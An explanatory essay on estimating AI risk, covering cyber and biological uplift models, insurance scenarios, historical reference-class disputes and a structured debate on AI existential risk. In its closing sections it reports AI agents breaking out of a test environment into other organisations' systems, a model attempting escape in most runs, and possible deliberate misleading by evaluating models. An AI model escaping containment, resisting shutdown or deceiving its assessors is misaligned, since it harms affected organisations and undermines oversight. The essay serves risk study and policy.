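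The estimates suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm from seven of the nine kinds of attack and reduced it for the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The reduction was partly because the language model estimated that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and partly because its ranges were narrower than the original ones. The narrower ranges left out some of the worst outcomes, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

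Good records of cybercrime are also hard to find. Criminals rarely publicize their failures, and companies may hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about one-thirtieth of the central estimate. The FBI's figure is lower partly because it covers only complaints the FBI received, which leaves out unreported crimes, and partly because the global estimate includes spending on defense.

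Anterola and colleagues estimate the probability of success using a simulated attack on a company network that requires 32 steps. No model released before 2026 completed the whole attack, but two models released in April 2026 did. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues note that 2 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. A simulated network may also be easier or harder to break into than a real one.

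With these inputs and many assumptions of their own, they calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. The result is proportional to the starting estimate, so the ends of that estimate's range would give $14 billion and $136 billion. The calculation leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders, and they present it as an illustration, not a forecast.

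Most of the $68 billion comes from huge numbers of small crimes such as phishing, so the total is little help in estimating the chance that a single AI-assisted attack will cause more than $1 billion in damage. Murray and colleagues warn that experts find it hard to account for rare disasters when estimating an average, and suggest modeling the largest losses separately.

Step-by-step models can also report a range of outcomes. A computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total harm and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs with losses above $1 billion estimates the chance of such losses. But *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) notes that every run depends on the modeler's assumptions about how the parts are related, so more runs cannot correct a false assumption of independence.

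The risk models can also become outdated quickly. SaferAI chose a hacking test called Cybench partly because the best AI systems still failed much of it, with a top score of about 55 percent. By July 2026 the top score was about 93 percent, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the test because it was so easy that it could not distinguish between the best systems.

### Biological attacks have almost none

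The same formula is much harder to use for biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues describe the base rate of successful, sophisticated attacks in modern times as "effectively zero". The few attacks on record differ widely in who carried them out and how, so they make a poor reference class. Nobody has observed how often attackers complete every step, and the death toll from a successful attack is hypothetical.

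Murray and colleagues point out that the clean record still limits how high the rate can be. By the rule of three, 30 years without an attack would suggest a rate below about one per decade. That doesn't help much in judging whether AI has raised the annual chance from 0.1 to 1 percent, because both figures are well below the limit.

Researchers can instead test some of the steps. In an exercise by the research organization RAND, teams planned hypothetical attacks with or without a language model, and the viability of their plans did not differ significantly. In later trials by Anthropic, people helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory protocols as people without it, and those helped by Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anterola and colleagues caution that these trials were small and reported without margins of error, so the difference between the two models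 may be due to chance.

The chance of a successful attack doesn't rise in proportion to the quality of the plan. If attackers already complete the planning step 90 percent of the time, perfect AI assistance with planning would raise the overall chance by only about a ninth. The harder steps require materials and practical laboratory skill, which language models have so far affected less. Anterola and colleagues warn that this may not last, because AI-designed biology and automated laboratories are starting to make those steps easier.

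A simple chain of steps can also understate the risk by ignoring alternatives. Suppose an attacker has two independent ways to complete a step, each with a 10 percent chance of working. An attacker who can try both has a 19 percent chance of completing the step, so a model that includes only one would underestimate the risk by almost half.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a numerical threshold for biological risk. Experts can estimate each step, but there are no past attacks to check their estimates against or to provide a base rate. Splitting the problem into steps still shows which measurements are missing, mainly how much AI helps with the practical steps.

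### Pricing events that have not happened

Insurers sometimes have to estimate losses from events with no precedent. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the government gives them hypothetical attacks and asks what each would cost them. Carpenter and colleagues quote one in which a car bomb spreads radioactive material through Atlanta. It specifies the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction, so an insurer can work out which customers would be affected and add up the losses from property damage, lost business and injured workers.

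That level of detail makes it easier to estimate severity but not frequency. The chance of a bomb at that corner at that time is practically zero, while the chance of a similar attack somewhere in the country is much higher. The Atlanta exercise requires only loss estimates, so insurers can complete it without estimating either probability.

Carpenter and colleagues want to extend this method to AI and have underwriters estimate probabilities as well. They sort possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. Each new scenario moves a disaster from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where underwriters can examine it. Medical regulators rarely have to deal with kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. When a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs,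 so they mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it.

The proposal keeps the people who write the scenarios independent of those who estimate their probabilities. This seems wise, because a writer who has spent weeks on a scenario may overestimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues also want scenarios to explain what causes each event and what might stop it. This explanation can show that a frightening scenario depends on several unlikely steps, so the process may lower some estimates as well as raise others.

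A vivid story can make an event seem more likely, even though each added detail makes the story less likely to happen exactly as told. Adding up the prices of many scenarios would also count some risks twice if the scenarios overlap, and would miss any risk that nobody had imagined.

In 2026, insurers still had no systematic history of claims for AI agents. Scenarios could help an insurer decide how much it can afford to lose on a single faulty model used by thousands of its customers. To set a fair premium, the insurer would also need to estimate how often such faults occur.

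### What the 2026 workshop left unsolved

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and policy to discuss these methods. The experts broadly agreed that tests of AI models show whether a capability exists, but not how often people would use it or how much harm would follow. Records of real attacks often omit which tools the attackers used. Databases of software vulnerabilities, for example, typically don't record whether anyone used AI to find or exploit a flaw.

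The data on attacks without AI may also get worse. SaferAI's method compares the risk with AI to the risk without it, but as attackers adopt AI for routine work, there will be fewer attacks without AI to measure. Researchers would then have to recruit people, give only some of them access to AI and compare the results. These experiments can measure how much AI helps with a task, but not how many people would attempt a crime.

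Language models used in place of scarce experts would be helping to assess risks from systems like themselves. They may share those systems' blind spots, and more capable models might give misleading answers on purpose. The participants wanted more research on this approach but did not agree on how far to trust it.

They also had no good way to handle steps that affect one another. A model with 5 uncertain quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with 10 quantities has 45. Most current models avoid this problem by assuming the quantities are independent. Nobody has the data to estimate every relationship, and guessing could add more uncertainty than it removes. This is a reason to prefer simpler models, even though splitting an event into more steps often makes each step easier to estimate.

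Most models also cover only a few of the ways a disaster could happen, so some participants thought their totals should be read as lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is serious enough to act on, but not that a system is safe. However, a total is a lower bound only if the individual estimates are sound, and they may be too high.

Validation is the hardest problem because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare a model with, as engineers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods. The workshop's participants suggested building several models with different assumptions and seeing where the results agree. If the same safeguard ranks as the most effective in every model, a company has some reason to adopt it, even when the models' estimates of the total harm differ widely. However, this agreement is weak evidence if all the models rely on the same experts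 or treat the steps as independent.

Researchers could also check one step of a risk model at a time. For example, they could ask experts to predict how much an AI system would help novice hackers complete a task, then run the experiment and compare the predictions with the result. An expert who did well would deserve more trust on similar steps. The experiment would not show whether that expert could predict how many criminals would try the attack, the kind of question on which SaferAI's panel disagreed most.

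## How disputes over reference classes have been settled

Experts who start from different reference classes can argue for years over which past cases count, but some of these disputes have been settled. A spacecraft accident ended one, an appeals court ended another, and the British Treasury tried to prevent one type of dispute with a rule. Most of these methods are slow, and some work only after the harm has happened.

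### The record: losing a Space Shuttle

Before the Challenger accident in January 1986, people at NASA disagreed by a factor of 1,000 about the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, found that working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

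A safety officer had used nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights as a reference class and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Those flights included new designs with undiscovered faults, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, and that slightly under 1 in 100 might be possible with special care. A shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk.

NASA officials rejected past rocket launches as a reference class for the Space Shuttle because those rockets had carried no crew. With people on board, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The objection had some merit, since crewed rockets are inspected more carefully. But to reduce the failure rate of mature rockets to the rate managers claimed, the extra care would have had to prevent all but one in 4,000 failures, and nobody had shown that it did. Jones's *The Challenger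 tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* traces the problem to the 1960s, when estimates of the chance of a fatal Apollo accident alarmed managers so much that they stopped the analysis.

The first 24 shuttle flights returned safely, which did almost nothing to settle the dispute. The chance of such a run was 79 percent if the engineers were right and nearly 100 percent if the managers were. Someone who was undecided at first would have become 56 percent sure that the managers were closer. Then Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. A loss was 1,000 times as likely at the engineers' rate as at the managers', so the same person would have become more than 99 percent sure that the engineers were closer.

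NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and ended the program in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39 percent at the engineers' estimated rate of 1 in 100, and about one in a million at the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000.

The engineers won, but they had been too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk at each stage of the program. It put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). A news report reproduced on collectSPACE gives slightly different figures from NASA's review, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If those are right, the chance of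 24 safe flights in a row was about 7 percent.

The crude rocket record came closest to NASA's later estimate for the shuttle's first flight. Doubling its failure rate of 1 in 25 to account for the two boosters gives about 1 in 12, which matches NASA's figure. The match is partly a coincidence, because NASA's estimate also covers other causes, such as the debris that destroyed Columbia. But it was reasonable to keep early failures in the class, because the shuttle was itself new.

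Detailed calculations did worse. Two early ones gave a risk of 1 in 35 and a risk of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a thorough calculation would have shown at the time, mostly because the calculation would have missed or underrated the causes of both later accidents. Calculated reactor risks were similarly too low compared with the accident record.

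Feynman thought NASA could have settled the question without losing a shuttle. If the chance of failure were 1 in 100,000, the flights should have been almost free of trouble. Instead, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on several flights. Officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

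### A court: how much heroin Charles Shonubi carried

In December 1991, customs officers at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport arrested Charles Shonubi, who had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin before flying in from Nigeria. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips. Federal guidelines based the sentence on the total quantity, including heroin from uncharged trips, but nobody knew how much he had carried on those. Weinstein multiplied the 427.4 grams by eight and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months in prison. The last load alone would have led to a sentence of 78 to 97 months.

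An appeals court rejected the calculation in 1993 and asked for "specific evidence", such as drug records, admissions or testimony. Judge Weinstein then held a long hearing, where the government produced records of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport after swallowing heroin. The Second Circuit describes the estimates in its ruling on the next appeal, *United States v. Shonubi* (1997).

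| Method | Heroin carried on all eight trips |
|---|---|
| Last load multiplied by eight | 3,419 grams |
| Random draws from the 117 smugglers' loads | 75% chance of more than 3,140 grams |
| Small first load, rising in equal steps to the last | 1,930 grams |
| The same, but with slower learning | 1,479 grams |
| Weinstein's own model, for trips more likely than not to have involved heroin | 2,110 grams |
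| Weinstein's own model, for trips at least 95% likely to have involved heroin | 752 grams |

The government's expert and the court's own experts used the same reference class of 117 smugglers, but their estimates differed by up to a factor of two because they made different assumptions about Shonubi's earlier loads. The government's expert assumed that these loads were like those of the other smugglers. The court's experts assumed that smugglers learn to swallow more with practice, and used the smallest of the 117 loads for the first trip.

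Weinstein settled on a quantity between 1,000 and 3,000 grams and, with a penalty for obstruction of justice, imposed 151 months again. In January 1997, five years after Shonubi's arrest, the appeals court overturned that sentence too and ordered a new one based on the 427.4 grams, plus the obstruction penalty.

The appeals judges accepted that the 117 smugglers arguably gave some basis for an estimate, but they objected that the guidelines punished uncharged conduct as severely as a conviction would. A sentence that long needed evidence of what Shonubi himself had done, and the records covered only other people. The Second Circuit did accept an estimate of his last load based on weighing the heroin in 4 of the 103 balloons. A chemist had picked those four at random, but the 117 smugglers had all been caught, and smugglers who get caught may differ from those who don't. If officers are more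 likely to catch people with large loads, for example, the average load of the 117 is too high an estimate for trips on which the smuggler wasn't caught.

The court still required specific evidence of drug quantities in *United States v. Pauling* in 2019, according to an extract published by Alexi. Applied to AI, the same standard would stop a regulator from penalizing a company only because other companies' models had failed. That seems fair for punishment, but it would be a poor standard for precautions, because a new model has no record of its own when people have to decide whether to release it. The court also never found out how much heroin Shonubi had carried, and only decided which side the uncertainty should count against.

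### Statistics: testing classes on known cases

Lawyers choose reference classes strategically. Suppose a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill at least doubled her risk. She will want to be compared with women under 50 who have no family history of cancer, because their ordinary risk is low. The company will want to compare her with smokers, because she smokes and their ordinary risk is higher. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) notes that a jury would laugh at a class of women who own blue handbags and like sushi. No competent lawyer would propose that class, so juries have to choose between classes that both sound reasonable.

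Cheng proposes treating each class as a statistical model and asking which is likely to predict best. A very narrow class is like a curve that wiggles to pass close to every point on a graph. It fits the recorded cases closely but predicts new ones badly, because it has also fitted their random variation. A very broad class misses real differences. Statisticians have several formulas for balancing the two, and one of the best known is the Akaike information criterion:

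AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and *L* is the probability it assigns to that data. The model with the lower score is better.

The hospitals considering an AI agent that orders medication could use this approach. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hospitals with ordinary prescribing software had a serious accident. One manager wants a single accident rate for all hospitals, and another wants a separate rate for those with AI agents.

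| Hospitals with agents | Score for one shared rate | Score for two separate rates | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accident in 10 hospitals | 206.2 | 206.6 | One shared rate |
| 6 accidents in 100 hospitals | 248.1 | 245.5 | Two separate rates |

With ten agent hospitals, the formula narrowly favors a shared rate even though the agents' observed rate is five times as high, because one accident in ten hospitals could easily be bad luck. With 100 hospitals, the difference justifies a separate class, even though the agents' observed rate is lower than before.

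The method fails when the outcome has never happened. If neither kind of hospital had ever had an accident, both models would fit the data perfectly, and the formula would select the shared rate just because it is simpler. If forecasters used the formula to choose between classes of AI systems for predicting a takeover, it would likewise select the broadest class, without any evidence that the class was a good guide.

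Cheng acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the single best class. This matters less in court, because a jury only has to decide which side's proposal is better, though both could be poor.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, suggests the simpler approach of finding the features associated with a difference in the outcome and using the cases that share all of them with the case in question. For Shonubi, being a Nigerian drug smuggler was plausibly relevant to the size of his loads, but his day job as a toll collector was not. When few or no cases share all the relevant features, somebody has to combine the figures from broader classes. Reichenbach had no way to do this, and Franklin says the problem is still unsolved. The same problem arises for AI agents when ordinary software and human hackers have very different records.

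Neither method would have saved Weinstein's sentence, because the appeals court objected to relying on other people's records at all. Statistics has been more useful for public works. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* compared dozens of finished projects, including 63 light rail schemes, and found that light rail had cost overruns statistically similar to those of other railways. It therefore recommended estimating a tram line's cost from the broader class, since using trams alone would discard useful information.

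### An official rule: the Edinburgh tram

The British Treasury tried to stop planners from arguing about their own projects. In guidance from 2003, it told them to add a percentage to their cost estimates to correct for optimism, and to reduce that percentage only if they had evidence that they were managing the risks. The percentages came from a study of 50 large public projects. The following year, the transport ministry published *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), which gave more detailed figures from 260 transport projects, including 46 railways.

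| Acceptable chance of exceeding the budget | Addition for a rail project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 5% | 80% |

According to Flyvbjerg, reference class forecasting was first put to practical use in project management for one of Edinburgh's planned tram lines. The city should have been a model case, but the planners of its tram network avoided the rule in stages.

In 2005 the tram's planners classed it as a "standard" civil engineering project, although the guidance put light rail in the "non-standard" group. That lowered the starting addition for optimism from 66 to 44 percent. In the Treasury's data, the standard group consisted of three road schemes. The planners then cut the figure to 24 percent because they were making progress in managing 237 identified risks. By the following year they had dropped the addition and relied on their own risk calculation. In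 the final business case of 2007, they set an allowance of 15 percent, which they said had a 90 percent chance of being enough. Based on the record of earlier railways, the allowance at that level of confidence should have been 68 percent.

The planners said in their defence that their allowance was larger than the official rule required for a project at such a late stage. Under that rule, the allowance was the average calculated risk plus 6 percent of the total cost. The inquiry's experts checked the planners' own figures and found that their allowance was smaller, at £51.6 million compared with £72.6 million under the rule.

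The planners had a reason to prefer low estimates. Arup's *Edinburgh Tram Line 1 Review of Business Case* (2004) put the benefits of one line at only 1.21 times its costs and warned that fairly small changes in costs or revenues could make the case for it marginal.

The tram opened in 2014, having cost 52 percent more than planned after inflation. Adding the middle figure of 40 percent to the budget would have been too little, but adding the cautious figure of 57 percent would have been enough. The reference class gave a much better estimate than the planners did, as long as decision-makers used the cautious figure. The overrun was not unusual, and about 6 percent of the light rail projects in the inquiry's data exceeded their budgets by 143 percent or more.

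The inquiry's experts thought the official 6 percent addition for late-stage projects was too low and had no support in the data. The expected overrun also depends on the reference class. For a later extension of the tram, Oxford Global Projects used 89 projects with a median overrun of about 17 percent, less than half the 40 percent in the older guidance for railways. The Department for Transport has since commissioned an update with more projects, described in its *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*.

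A rule like this can work even if people disagree about why costs rise. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, reports a bitter dispute over whether optimism and deception explain the overruns, as Flyvbjerg believes. A city can add 57 percent to its budget without knowing who is right, but someone needs the authority to stop it from putting its tram in the same class as a bypass.

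### A structured debate: skeptics and worriers on AI

After the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament left experts and superforecasters far apart on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024. The team recruited 11 people who were skeptical about the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried, mostly AI safety researchers and others who had researched the subject well.

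The debate ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median worried participant.

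| Median answer | Skeptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Neither side won the debate, and the worried group's median estimate went only from 250 times the skeptics' to 167 times. Little of that small change came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released shortly before. Only one mentioned a base rate, the frequency with which other species died out after humans appeared.

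Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because both groups could summarize each other's arguments well. They agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and their estimates of severe harm over 1,000 years were fairly close. They disagreed partly about reference classes. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived.

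The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project whose organizers picked participants for their opposing views, so some stubbornness was to be expected. One reader suggested that the group worried about AI relied on long theoretical arguments because predicting a break with history takes more explaining than predicting that history will continue. Another reader agreed, but replied that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows which side is right about AI.

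### What would change their minds

The participants and organizers also came up with about 250 ideas for events by 2030 that would change the participants' estimates. Worried participants would respond most to progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Skeptics would respond most to new lethal technologies and to AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups cared whether people they respected had changed their minds and whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

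The question about self-copying AI was among the best indicators found, yet the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points for a typical pair.

A calculation shows why no single indicator could do much more. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an event that would raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe to 20 percent. Their estimate today must be at least 10 percent of 20 percent, or 2 percent. A skeptic whose estimate is only 0.12 percent can therefore give such an event at most a 0.6 percent chance, so they must think that evidence strong enough to bring the two sides together is unlikely to appear.

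Most of the indicators will not be settled until 2030. The loss-of-control incidents of July and August 2026 bear on the question about METR but do not clearly answer it. Agents broke out of a test environment and into other organizations' systems, which is part of what the question describes, but it also describes making copies, gathering resources and resisting a shutdown. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement had already complained that the wording was unclear. The question might require only that spare copies start up when one is switched off, or it might require an AI system to spread through secure computer networks, which is much harder.

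A related question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It did so in 2025, five years earlier than the tournament's experts had expected and ten years earlier than its superforecasters had. But participants in the later debate said progress in many AI abilities would barely change their views on extinction.

The participants are anonymous, so only a new survey of the same people could show whether the 2026 incidents changed their estimates. The skeptics said they wanted demonstrations and distrusted theory, so their estimates should have changed more than the worried group's. Worried participants who already expected agents to escape would have had little reason to change theirs. Even the skeptics' change would probably be small. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a highly informative indicator with a skeptic who starts at 1 percent, rises to 3.4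 percent if the event happens and falls to 0.4 percent if it doesn't. Even if the event happened, that person would still be far below the worried group's 20 percent.

### Before an AI catastrophe

Track records and statistical comparison can already settle disputes about AI failures that happen often and do limited harm. Waymo and the insurers' institute disagreed about how to count human crashes, but after millions of miles both found that the robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. Disputes about AI agents could end the same way if companies published comparable counts of failures.

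Waiting for the record to settle a dispute about a catastrophe means waiting for the event that people want to prevent. Before then, a near miss such as the shuttle's damaged seals can discredit a claim that the chance of disaster is close to zero, though it cannot show whether the chance is 1 or 5 percent. The break-ins of 2026 discredited the claim that agents would almost never attack real companies during a test. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require many other things to go wrong as well.

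An official rule is the most practical way to act before the two sides agree. For example, a regulator could require developers to assume that a new model will try to leave its test environment as often as the previous one did, until tests show otherwise. Claude Mythos 5 tried in 59 percent of runs in one Anthropic test, so its successor would have started at that figure. About 300 independent runs without an attempt would justify an upper limit of 1 percent. To avoid a repeat of Edinburgh, the regulator would have to choose the comparison itself and lower the figure only because of results, not plans for managing the risk.

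Such a rule would be much less secure for catastrophes. The British figures came from hundreds of finished projects, while any starting figure for an AI catastrophe would be partly a political choice about how much caution to require. Structured debate could help even if the two sides never agree on a probability. They could decide in advance which near misses would justify a stricter rule, and define them precisely enough to prevent later disputes.
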